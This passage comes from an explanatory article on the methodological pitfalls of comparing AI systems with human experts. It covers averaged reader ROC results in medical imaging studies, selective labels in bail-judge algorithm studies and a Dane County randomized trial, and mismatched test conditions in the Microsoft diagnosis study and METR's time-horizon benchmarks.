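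Sometimes people outperform the software even when their results are averaged. *Evaluation of Computer‐aided Detection for Identifying Missed Gastric Cancer* (2026) combines all the trainees' answers into one result and all the experts' into another. The software and the trainees each detected 15.0% of the lesions and the experts detected 12.7%, but the differences weren't significant. Specificity was higher for the trainees (93.7%) and experts (95.9%) than for the software (88.5%). Averaging can't explain this advantage, because it can only have made the trainees and experts look worse.

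*Multiscale Spatial Fusion Feature‐Driven Characterization of Gastric Cancer Invasive Margins* (2026) is harder to judge. It reports an average accuracy of 0.609 for 16 radiologists and 0.925 for the model. Averaging alone could produce a gap that large only if some radiologists flagged nearly everybody and others nearly nobody. That is unlikely, but a plot of the 16 individual results would show whether it happened. Results for EchoNext, a model that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, are also hard to judge. NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital system that took part in testing it, says that it correctly identified 77% of heart problems, while 13 cardiologists working without AI identified 64%. The single percentage for the cardiologists doesn't show how much their thresholds differed.

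The bias can also affect comparisons between people working alone and people working with an AI. If an AI's advice moved Readers A and B to the same false-positive rate of 0.34, their average sensitivity would rise from 0.50 to 0.58 without either becoming better at telling ill patients from healthy ones. The service would improve, but the readers could achieve the same improvement without the AI by agreeing on a threshold.

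In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), average sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5% with the AI, and average specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%. The researchers also drew an ROC curve for each reader and averaged the curves, and the AUC rose from 0.689 to 0.909. More consistent thresholds can't explain that increase, because each curve covers all of a reader's thresholds, so the readers did distinguish abnormal scans better with the AI's help.

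Researchers who know about the problem don't always avoid it. Mastrianni and colleagues, who include scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, analyzed a Dutch study in which 12 radiologists rated mammograms from 0 to 100. Because of the drawbacks of averaging, they used the radiologist ranked sixth by AUC. But for the Swedish data, which recorded only yes-or-no decisions, they plotted an average point. Using the middle radiologist avoids the geometric error but makes the result depend on one person. Even with ratings on a 100-point scale, fitting a smooth curve changed that radiologist's AUC from 0.934 to 0.921.

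Meta-analyses can inherit the bias from the studies they combine. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of radiologists working with and without AI. The review fitted summary ROC curves across studies, as Oakden-Rayner and Palmer would recommend, but where a study gave only individual readers' results, it averaged them first. A curve fitted through averages can't recover the accuracy lost by averaging within each study. The review's estimate for unaided clinicians may therefore be too low, at a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.82. The estimate for clinicians with AI, 0.79 and 0.87, may also be too low, and by a different amount if the AI made their thresholds more alike.

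Averaging can put algorithms at a disadvantage in the same way. *Systematic reviews of medical machine learning* (2026) argues that reviewers usually shouldn't pool the AUC, sensitivity or specificity of different models, except when the same model was tested on different samples. A hospital buys one model at one threshold, and the average of 20 models with different thresholds may not describe any of them. Comparing that average with a single experienced doctor is unfair to the best of the models, and to any model whose only fault is that its threshold differs from the others'.

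## What did comparisons of algorithms with bail judges find?

Most of the medical studies above had a diagnosis for every patient, so researchers could check each of the doctors' answers. Bail records don't show whether defendants who stayed in jail would have skipped court or committed a crime if released. Such data have selective labels, meaning that the outcome is recorded only for cases decided one way.

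In the two-by-two table, an evaluator can count a judge's misses and true negatives because those defendants went free. A jailed defendant could be a true positive or a false alarm, so the evaluator can calculate neither sensitivity nor specificity. If the algorithm would jail someone the judge released, the evaluator can check the records for what that person did, but no such record exists if the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed.

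One shortcut is to test the algorithm only on released defendants. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) got an AUC of 0.707 this way for a model of defendants in New York City. They point out that this result doesn't show whether the model would improve on the judges. Even an excellent model couldn't help if judges already jailed exactly the riskiest defendants, while a poor model could help if judges released people at random.

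Another approach is imputation, which fills in each missing outcome from released defendants who look similar in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues show how this can go wrong with the example of a gang tattoo that judges can see but that is missing from the data. Suppose 20 of 100 young defendants have the tattoo. The judge jails those 20 and releases the other 80, and 8 of the 80 miss court. An evaluator who assumes that the 20 would have behaved like the 80 will predict that 10 defendants would miss court if an algorithm released all 100. If 12 of the 20 would have missed court, the true number is 20.

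Imputation therefore favors the algorithm when judges make good use of information missing from the data, but it favors the judges when they misread that information and jail people who are safer than the data suggest.

### Judges in New York City

In a 2018 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Kleinberg and colleagues studied records of 758,027 defendants who were arrested between 2008 and 2013 and whose cases involved a bail decision. They set aside 203,338 cases, trained a machine-learning model on 80% of the rest and tested it on the other 20%. The model used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

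New York law requires bail judges to consider only whether a defendant will return to court. "Crime" in the New York results therefore means a missed court date, unless stated otherwise.

The model gave the riskiest 1% of defendants an average 62.6% chance of missing court. Judges released 48.5% of them, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The last figure involves no imputation because it counts only defendants who were released. But it doesn't prove that the judges misjudged the risk. They may have known these defendants were risky and considered jail worse than a missed court date.

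Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones to separate the two explanations. Because the city assigns cases roughly at random, judges in the same courthouse on the same weekday in the same month see similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter judges had ranked defendants as the model did and just set a lower limit on risk, all their extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did.

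### Contraction

The same comparison provides a way to score the algorithm without guessing any outcomes. It is called contraction, and the five researchers behind the New York study also described it in a 2017 computer science paper led by Himabindu Lakkaraju. It has four steps:

1. Take the defendants released by the most lenient judges, whose outcomes are all known.
2. Remove the riskiest of them, in the order of the algorithm's predictions, until the release rate matches that of a stricter group of judges.
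3. Count the missed court dates among those who remain.
4. Compare that count with the stricter judges' actual results.

The table shows the results for the second most lenient fifth of judges. All figures are relative to the most lenient fifth.

| Who chooses the extra detentions | Extra people jailed per 1,000 defendants | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter judges | 66 | 9.9% |
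| Algorithm, jailing as many people | 66 | 20.1% |
| Algorithm, matching the judges' results | 28 | 9.9% |
| Imitation of the judges, jailing as many people | 66 | 13.4% |

The last row comes from a model that Kleinberg and colleagues trained to predict whether a judge would jail somebody, without data on outcomes. The model imitates the judges' decisions but lacks information that wasn't recorded in the data, such as a defendant's manner in court. If judges used that information well, they should have made better decisions than the model. They did worse, which suggests that what they saw in court misled them more often than it helped. The model could also have done better because combining many judges' decisions can cancel out individual quirks, but models of single judges outperformed the real decisions too.

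Contraction is not purely a test of the algorithm alone, because the lenient judges make the first detentions and the algorithm only adds to them. If those judges were unusually good at spotting hidden risk, the algorithm's results would partly reflect their skill. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model on the people the lenient judges had released and using it to predict outcomes for people the stricter judges had released. Unusual skill among the lenient judges would have made these predictions too low, but they were about right.

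The method also can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone even the lenient judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to use imputation to estimate the effect of letting the algorithm make every decision.

### The headline figures, and how much depends on imputation

In this simulation the algorithm ranks all defendants by risk and releases the safest. At the judges' release rate of 73.6%, missed court dates fall by 24.7%. If the algorithm instead matches the judges' rate of missed court dates, it jails 41.8% fewer people, or about 154 of every 1,000 defendants instead of 264. It does better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases.

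Most of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom the judges had released, and their outcomes are known. Kleinberg and colleagues also tested an assumption much less favorable to the algorithm: at each level of predicted risk, the share of defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed would all have missed court. The gains shrank to about 14% fewer missed court dates or about 18% fewer people jailed. The algorithm therefore still does better than the judges even if the most lenient ones never jailed anyone needlessly. This isn't the worst case, though, because the test still treats the other jailed defendants as similar to released ones.

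The researchers repeated the simulation with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large US counties, counting rearrests as well as missed court dates. The algorithm could have reduced crime by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jailed 24.5% fewer people without increasing crime. These data don't identify the judges, so nobody could check the result by contraction.

The New York judges already received a recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the comparison is between a new algorithm and judges who had a weak one, rather than judges working alone. The checklist predicted only modestly well, and judges seem to have given it little weight.

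### Did the judges have other goals?

An algorithm that predicts missed court dates could beat judges on that outcome because the judges were trying to prevent violence, which would be an example of omitted payoff bias. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore scored the same simulated decisions on other outcomes. At the judges' release rate, an algorithm trained only on missed court dates also reduced rearrests by 11.1% and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. An algorithm trained on those three violent crimes reduced rearrests for them by 57.3% and still did better than the judges on missed court dates.

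Judges may also care about racial equity. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the people the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the algorithm would have jailed. When the researchers capped the number of Black and Hispanic defendants jailed at the judges' totals, the algorithm lost almost none of its advantage. Another version of the algorithm reduced both missed court dates and the minority share of the jail population.

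These checks make the obvious alternative goals unlikely explanations for the judges' results, but the data don't include employment or family circumstances. To address those factors, Kleinberg and colleagues rely on a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that gave 8 of 16 judges guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges' decisions moved toward the guidelines, which the researchers consider inconsistent with judges who were already deciding as well as they could. But Albright found that a recommendation can change bail decisions even when judges already have the risk scores, perhaps because it reduces the blame for a bad outcome. The Philadelphia judges might have followed the guidelines for the same reason, which weakens the researchers' inference.

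### Judges who see the score and overrule it

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges received risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overruled 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detain recommendations. The study compares judges assisted by the algorithm with the algorithm alone, and counts both missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct.

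Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate among defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. Like the matched comparison described earlier, this method penalizes worse ranking of defendants but not leniency or strictness.

The algorithm would release some people whom judges detained, so its misconduct rate is partly unknown. To estimate it, the researchers took all defendants below a given risk score and plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of these defendants the judge released. They fitted a straight line through the judges and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Because judges receive similar defendants, the line's value at 100% estimates the misconduct rate if everybody below that score were released. Repeating this at different scores gives the algorithm's estimated misconduct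 rate at different release rates.

By this method, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second half, so luck doesn't explain the differences between them.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. To study what good judges do differently, Angelova and colleagues used a broader group, which included every judge for whom there was no strong evidence of underperformance. This group had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the remaining judges were 3.5 points above it. Both groups used the information in the score in much the same way and overruled it about equally often. The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance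 to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on racial disparities.

Angelova and colleagues also report that 69% of judges would have done better by releasing people at random. This claim is much less secure. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the fitted line gives a rate of 14.7% for all defendants. Since judges released 83% of defendants, both figures can be right only if about 9% of the detained would have committed misconduct. That is surprisingly low, because judges detained high-scoring defendants far more often than others. If detained defendants had behaved like released ones with the same recommendation, about 21% of them would have committed misconduct.

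Either the judges chose very badly among defendants with similar scores, as Angelova and colleagues conclude, or the straight line's estimate is too low. The line's standard error of 1 point becomes about 6 points when applied only to the detained, so the data don't rule out a rate of 21% among them. At that rate, random release would produce misconduct in about 16.7% of cases, and the average judge would do better than that. The algorithm would still beat the average judge, but by roughly 1.5 points instead of 2.4.

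If the researchers drop the line and assume only that each detained defendant might or might not have committed misconduct, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version of the analysis extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the worst for the algorithm beyond that point. Under those assumptions, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

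### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided these assumptions by using an experiment. Their 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers 1,891 first-arrest cases from the Dane County trial. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and decided the other 943 without it. In each case, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without paying a deposit. The main outcome was new criminal activity.

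The researchers evaluate each system by the loss formula given earlier, in which a miss adds 1 to the loss and a false alarm adds ℓ. Because of selective labels, they cannot count the false alarms among people given cash bail, but random assignment lets them estimate how much the score changes that number. The invented figures below show why.

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with score | Difference |
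|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (misses) | 150 | 140 | −10 |
| Signature bond, no new crime (true negatives) | 600 | 610 | +10 |
| False alarms, if 700 people would commit no crime | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| False alarms, if 800 people would commit no crime | 200 | 190 | −10 |

Everyone who would commit no crime on a signature bond is either a true negative or a false alarm. Random assignment makes the total about the same in both groups, so each extra true negative means one fewer false alarm, whatever the total is. The unknown total cancels out, and

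difference in loss = (difference in misses) − ℓ × (difference in true negatives),

with each difference measured as a share of all cases. An evaluator can compute everything on the right-hand side, even though the loss of either system alone remains unknown.

In the real data, showing judges the score did not significantly change misses, false alarms or the overall error rate. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large improvement is unlikely.

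### Why the score alone can only be bounded

No group in the trial had its bail set by the score automatically. The recommendation is known for every case, however, so the researchers could compare it with the judge's decisions. These are the counts for the cases that the judge decided without seeing it:

| | Score recommends signature bond | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives signature bond | 510 | 195 |
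| Judge sets cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Only the cases where the judge and the score disagreed affect the comparison. The judge gave signature bonds to the 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, so their outcomes are known. If a quarter of them committed a new crime, which is the overall rate in the data, the score would have correctly flagged 49 people and wrongly flagged 146.

The outcomes for the 89 people in the opposite cell are unknown. If none of them would have committed a crime, the judge raised 89 false alarms that the score would have avoided. If all of them would have, the score would have missed 89 people whom the judge caught. The difference in loss between the score and the judge therefore lies somewhere between

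146ℓ − 49 − 89ℓ and 146ℓ − 49 + 89,

divided by the 943 cases. The lower limit is above zero, meaning that the judge must be better, whenever ℓ is more than about 0.86. The upper limit is above zero for every ℓ, so figures like these could never prove that the score is better. That would require more than 89 of the 195 to have committed new crimes.

Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the limits by combining both groups of cases, and they allow for chance variation. They found that the judge alone was preferable when a false alarm was at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. Below that ratio, the data didn't show which was preferable. They didn't find the score alone preferable at any ratio from 0.01 to 100, partly because so many of its outcomes are unknown, as the example shows.

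The break-even ratio depends on the outcome. In a 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues give 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crime. The judge was therefore preferable on violent crime unless missing a violent crime was more than about 2.9 times as bad as imposing unnecessary cash bail. Many people would consider it worse than that, and for them the trial is inconclusive.

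The researchers also asked Llama 3, an older language model, to decide the same cases, and it raised many more false alarms than the judge. The test put the model at a disadvantage because the prompt included instructions to consider unnecessary jail and the risks of release, but no information about how bad each was or how often arrestees committed new crimes. Hullman and colleagues would object to an experiment that gave human participants so little information.

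### What the Wisconsin trial leaves open

The results are interim, from about 40% of the cases enrolled, and they come from one county. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report, also found no benefit. About 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the score was available and 27% when it was not, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly. The score did change some decisions. Among defendants with a high risk score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the score was available and 58% when it was not.

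Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons why those changes had no visible effect. The score may have predicted poorly, since defendants with very different scores missed court at similar rates. Cash bail may also have done little to prevent misconduct. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

This second possibility complicates Ben-Michael and colleagues' measure, which defines a correct decision by what a person would do if released on a signature bond. Setting cash bail for someone who would commit a crime on a signature bond counts as a true positive, even if that person pays the bail and commits the crime anyway. The measure therefore favors whichever system sets cash bail more often, and here the score did. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say that considering outcomes under both decisions would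 require stronger assumptions.

The calculation also assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. But the lawyers on both sides could also see the score, and PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing where the official setting bail said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment." Hearing that might change a defendant's behavior, though probably not by much. PBS Wisconsin's report doesn't show whether that case was part of the trial.

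### Why the studies disagree

In New York and the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm beat most judges, while in Dane County the judge did at least as well as the score over a wide range of costs. The biggest difference in method is the threshold. The New York and mid-Atlantic studies set it so that the algorithm released as many people as the judges did. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as it stood, which was cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with about 25% for the judge. A harsher rule will usually raise more false alarms even if it ranks people well. The Dane County test is therefore fair for a county that would adopt the recommendation unchanged, but it is not a fair measure of how well the score predicts.

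A different threshold might not have improved the Dane County algorithm's results. Danser and colleagues' evidence suggests that its score barely separated high-risk from low-risk defendants there, whereas the other two algorithms were built and tested on local defendants. An algorithm's complexity seems to matter less. The mid-Atlantic algorithm is a simple points system, and when Angelova and colleagues replaced it with a machine-learning model like the one in New York, the share of judges the algorithm beat rose only from 90% to 95%.

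The choice of outcome probably explains little of the difference between the studies, because the New York and mid-Atlantic results hold for several kinds of misconduct. Differences between judges may explain more. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe one judge's decisions with and without the score. If one judge in ten can beat a good algorithm, we can't infer much about other judges from a study of one.

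The studies also differ in how much they assume. Without assumptions about detained defendants, Angelova and colleagues' data would be as inconclusive as much of the Dane County comparison. The table lists which side benefits from each choice.

| Choice or assumption | Which side it favors |
|---|---|
| Jailed defendants resemble similar released ones (imputation) | The algorithm, if judges use private information well; the judges, if it misleads them |
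| The most lenient judges have no special skill (contraction) | The algorithm, if they do |
| Misconduct follows a straight line up to 100% release | The algorithm, if the last people released are much riskier |
| Equal release rates | Judges who release too many or too few people, since their choice of rate goes unpunished |
| The score's recommendation is fixed | The judge, if another threshold would suit the costs better |
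| Unknown outcomes can take any value (bounds) | Neither, though an undecided result tends to leave the judge in charge |
| Correctness depends only on behavior after release | The system that sets cash bail more often |

The evidence that algorithms can rank defendants better than most judges is fairly strong, since it comes from two places and holds under several changes in method. It doesn't show that any particular score will improve decisions in a courtroom. The Dane County trial is better evidence on that question, and it found that the score it tested did not improve decisions.

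### When only the doctor's suspicions lead to a biopsy

In medicine, outcomes are often missing for the opposite group. Courts learn what happens to the people a judge releases, whereas a hospital may biopsy only the patients a doctor flags. The biopsies show which of the doctor's flags were correct, but any cancers the doctor missed stay hidden, at least for a while. If the evaluator records every patient without a biopsy as healthy, the doctor appears to have missed no cancers, and any cancer that only the algorithm finds counts as a false alarm.

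In the running example, the person flags 260 of 1,000 patients and catches 80 of the 100 who are ill. With its threshold at 0.09, the model flags 285 and catches 85. Suppose the person also flagged 70 of those 85 and cleared the other 15.

| | Person, true result | Model, true result | Person, as recorded | Model, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 20 | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| False alarms | 180 | 200 | 180 | 215 |
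| Sensitivity | 80% | 85% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Total cost, with a miss at 10 | 380 | 350 | 180 | 315 |

The model is better on the true results but looks far worse in the records. Even a perfect model could only match the person's recorded sensitivity of 100%, and the 20 cancers that only the model found would count as false alarms.

Leaving out patients without a biopsy doesn't solve the problem. The doctor flagged everyone who remains, so the doctor still has a sensitivity of 100% but now has a specificity of zero. The model can get credit for sparing some healthy patients a biopsy, while the doctor gets none for the healthy patients they cleared. Comparing the two is therefore unfair to the doctor on specificity alone and to the model on sensitivity alone.

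A better method is to biopsy everyone flagged by either the doctor or the model. The cancers that both missed remain hidden, but they add the same number of misses to each side, so they cancel out, as the unknown total did in the Dane County trial. In the example, the evaluator would learn that the model caught 5 more cancers and raised 20 more false alarms. These differences give the same break-even ratio of 4 as the full results.

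The objection is that some healthy patients would have a biopsy only because an untested model flagged them. Where a biopsy is risky, researchers can instead follow those patients and see who is later diagnosed with cancer. Follow-up takes longer and can miss slow-growing tumors, so researchers may still count some of the model's correct detections as false alarms.

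## Did the people and the model take the same test?

A comparison between a person and a model can be unfair if they worked under different conditions, even when the evaluators know the right answer to every case. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that their AI system correctly diagnosed 80% of a set of difficult medical cases, while experienced doctors averaged 20%. The researchers had told the doctors not to look anything up, and whether that was fair depends on the purpose of the test.

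In a 2020 paper, the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguished between performance, what a person or machine does on a particular test, and competence, the underlying ability. A person who could solve a problem may run out of time, and a model that has solved it may give the answer in a format that the grading software rejects. In both cases, the score understates competence.

The same language model can score very differently depending on the test setup. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026) tested how well models build software agents for businesses. GPT-5.5 scored 11.9% in the researchers' own framework and 33.3% in Codex, the coding tool made by its developer, OpenAI. The researchers' limits on time and computation didn't apply in Codex, which may account for some of the gap. But an evaluator who compared people's scores with the 11.9% figure would probably underrate the model.

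People can excuse any failure by claiming that the person or model had the ability to do better, just as they can by claiming a hidden goal. Anyone who claims that a person or model could have done better should therefore name the obstacle, so that an evaluator can remove it and repeat the test.

### Ten conditions that can differ

In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) recommend designing the test around the differences between human and machine abilities, giving both matching cases, and following good practice from psychology, such as running a pilot. They build on three rules from Firestone: limit machines like humans, limit humans like machines, and adapt the task to each.

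The table gives a typical mismatch for each condition. If the mismatch is reversed, so is the harm.

| Condition | Typical mismatch | Side it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Developers refine the model's prompt over many trials, but people get one untested version | People |
| Practice | The model has trained on thousands of similar cases, and people start cold | People |
| Examples | People see worked examples, and the model sees none | Model |
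| Information | A doctor has the patient's history, and the model has only the scan | Model |
| Tools | The model can run code, and people can't | People |
| Time | The deadline is too short for people to read the case | People |
| Pay | People earn the same however well they do | People |
| Answer format | Software rejects the model's answer over punctuation, while a human marker reads people's answers generously | Model |
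| Attempts | The model gets credit for its best answer out of several, and people answer once | People |
| Case mix | People judge a harder subset of the cases | People |

The number of attempts can greatly affect a model's score. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time. Scoring it on its best attempt is reasonable when the user can easily tell which answer is right, for example by running the code. Otherwise the user would have to guess which of the five answers to believe, so the model shouldn't get credit for the best one.

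Cowley and colleagues' own experiment shows how much results depend on the mix of cases. It tested one-shot learning, the ability to recognize a kind of object after seeing a single example. People have a lifetime of practice with real objects that the algorithm lacked, so the researchers used meaningless computer-generated shapes and named the classes with letters. They also gave participants blurred reminders, because people can't store an image perfectly as an algorithm can. Participants studied five examples from each of five classes and one example from a new class, then sorted six more objects. The researchers compared 134 people with an image-recognition algorithm on 200 trials.

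| Correct answers | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials, class with five examples | 92.7% | 94.6% |
| Easy trials, class with one example | 54.4% | 95.8% |
| Hard trials, class with five examples | 79.6% | 71.9% |
| Hard trials, class with one example | 36.7% | 70.4% |

On the hard trials, the algorithm did better with the familiar classes and much worse with the new one. If a share s of the hard objects comes from the new class, the two sides are equally accurate when

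79.6(1 − s) + 36.7s = 71.9(1 − s) + 70.4s,

which gives s = 19%. With 10% new objects, the algorithm wins by 75% to 72%. With 50%, it loses by 58% to 71%.

Even this careful design didn't fully separate performance from competence. The algorithm labeled each object by finding the most similar stored examples, but it had five examples of each familiar class and only one of the new class. Cowley and colleagues attribute its low scores to poor handling of this imbalance. A different rule for choosing the label might have done much better with the same stored images.

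### When identical conditions are unfair

The Microsoft study *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) gave doctors and AI systems nearly the same test. It turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the case file answers the questions and supplies the test results, making up realistic ones for tests that the published case doesn't mention.

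The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and no time limit. MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system, has one language model play a panel of five doctors who debate what to do next. The models are now old, but we can still learn from how the comparison was designed.

| | Correct diagnoses | Cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, on average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
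| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI figures cover all 304 cases, while the doctors saw only the 56 most recent. This mismatch doesn't explain the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set.

The ban on references is a more serious problem. Nori and colleagues barred search engines, language models and other online medical sources because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers. The AI systems couldn't search either, but a language model was trained on a great deal of medical text, whereas doctors are used to looking up what they don't remember. The rule therefore restricted the doctors more than the models. An offline library of textbooks and guidelines would have let the doctors work more normally without revealing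 the answers.

The doctors would have matched MAI-DxO's 79.9% only if references had helped them solve about three-quarters of the cases they missed. That seems unlikely with textbooks alone, though nobody tested it. Specialists might have narrowed the gap further. All 21 doctors were generalists, who in practice might refer such patients to someone else. Nori and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team. The question is especially relevant to the 85.5% figure, because the system that achieved it pooled the conclusions of several panels, while each doctor worked alone.

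None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. Family doctors mostly see minor illnesses and are right to consider common explanations first, but that habit puts them at a disadvantage when the cases were chosen for their difficulty. Microsoft's developers could adjust MAI-DxO to such cases using the 248 older ones. The study is good evidence that the system solves hard published cases better than generalists working from memory. A clinic would also need to know how often the system suspects a serious disease in patients with minor illnesses.

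Radiology studies often raise the share of disease for a practical reason: if one patient in 100 has cancer, a study needs about 10,000 scans to include 100 cancers. But changing the share also changes the best way to read a scan. Let k be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, as before. A reader should flag a scan when

strength of evidence > (healthy patients ÷ ill patients) ÷ k,

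where the strength of evidence is how many times likelier the scan's appearance would be if the patient were ill. The right-hand side is 99/k if 1% of patients are ill and 1/k if half are. The clinic therefore calls for evidence 99 times as strong as the test does, whatever k is.

Readers who keep their usual standard will miss too many cancers in the test, while those who adapt will raise more false alarms than they would at work. Telling them how common the disease is in the test makes the score fairer but no better as a guide to their ordinary work. The model is at a disadvantage instead if its developer set the threshold for a clinic and nobody resets it for the test.

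A model that gets only the scan is at an unfair disadvantage against a radiologist who also has the patient's history, if the hospital could give the model that history too. If the software can read only images, that is a real limitation and should count against it. Withholding the history from both would treat them equally, but it would put the radiologist, who is used to having it, at a disadvantage.

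Matched conditions are best for claims about ability, while realistic conditions are best for deciding who or what should do a job. Cowley and colleagues apply this reasoning to fatigue. Researchers studying how people learn from one example should keep participants from getting tired, but those asking who should do a tiring job should let them tire.

### How long each side gets

The time limit on a test can determine whether people or AI systems score higher. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, released RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents made quick progress but gained less from extra time. Testing both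 only at two hours would have made the agents look like far better researchers.

Those results are now out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and their abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR tracks this progress partly with the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

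The kind of task can matter as much as its length. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found models weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that the time-horizon tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier tasks. People who are good at messy work therefore get little credit for it in these tests.

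A time horizon also depends on how researchers time the people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's method, explains that people could work for up to eight hours and earned extra for speed or success. METR then took the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 8 hours, and two others run out of time but would have needed 16 hours each. The geometric mean is 4 hours for the two who finished, but would be 8 for all four. Ignoring the failures makes the task look shorter than it is, so a model that completes it gets too little credit.

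*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that accounting for failed human attempts raised models' time horizons by 28–47%. If the recorded human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the estimated time horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

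For the longest tasks, there may be no measured human times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR, where Cotra works, more often had to guess how long these tasks would take people. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is too wide to settle a close comparison between models, let alone to compare a model with a particular group of experts.

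Evaluators also have to decide whether to count only the time people spend working or all the time that passes. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using one of two AI models had eight hours of active time to make a program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Active time is the right measure if people's attention is scarce. A company in a hurry would care more about elapsed time, which includes any time spent waiting for the AI.

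Giving both sides the same amount of money would produce another result. Nori and colleagues put the computing cost of their AI system at about $0.15 per case. At an assumed wage of $120 an hour, that would buy 4.5 seconds of a doctor's time, compared with the 11.8 minutes the doctors spent. A 4.5-second test would show little about doctors' ability, though a health service with very little money may need to consider the difference in price.

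### Which people stand for human performance?

In the Microsoft study, the average doctor was right in 19.9% of cases and the best doctor in 41%. Using the best doctor rather than the average as "human performance" would roughly double the score the AI had to beat, although GPT-4o beat both.

Which people the model should be compared with depends on the claim. If a hospital wants to know whether software could do a radiologist's job, the right comparison is with typical radiologists. Comparing it with trainees would make the software look too good, and comparing it with leading specialists would make it look too bad. To support a claim that AI can do something no human can, an evaluator needs to compare it with the best experts available, working as a team if they would normally work that way.

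The top scorer in a group is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Each of the 21 doctors in Microsoft's study completed about 36 cases. If they had all been equally good, the highest score would probably still have been about 33% by chance. The doctor who scored 41% was therefore probably better than average, but might score lower on new cases.

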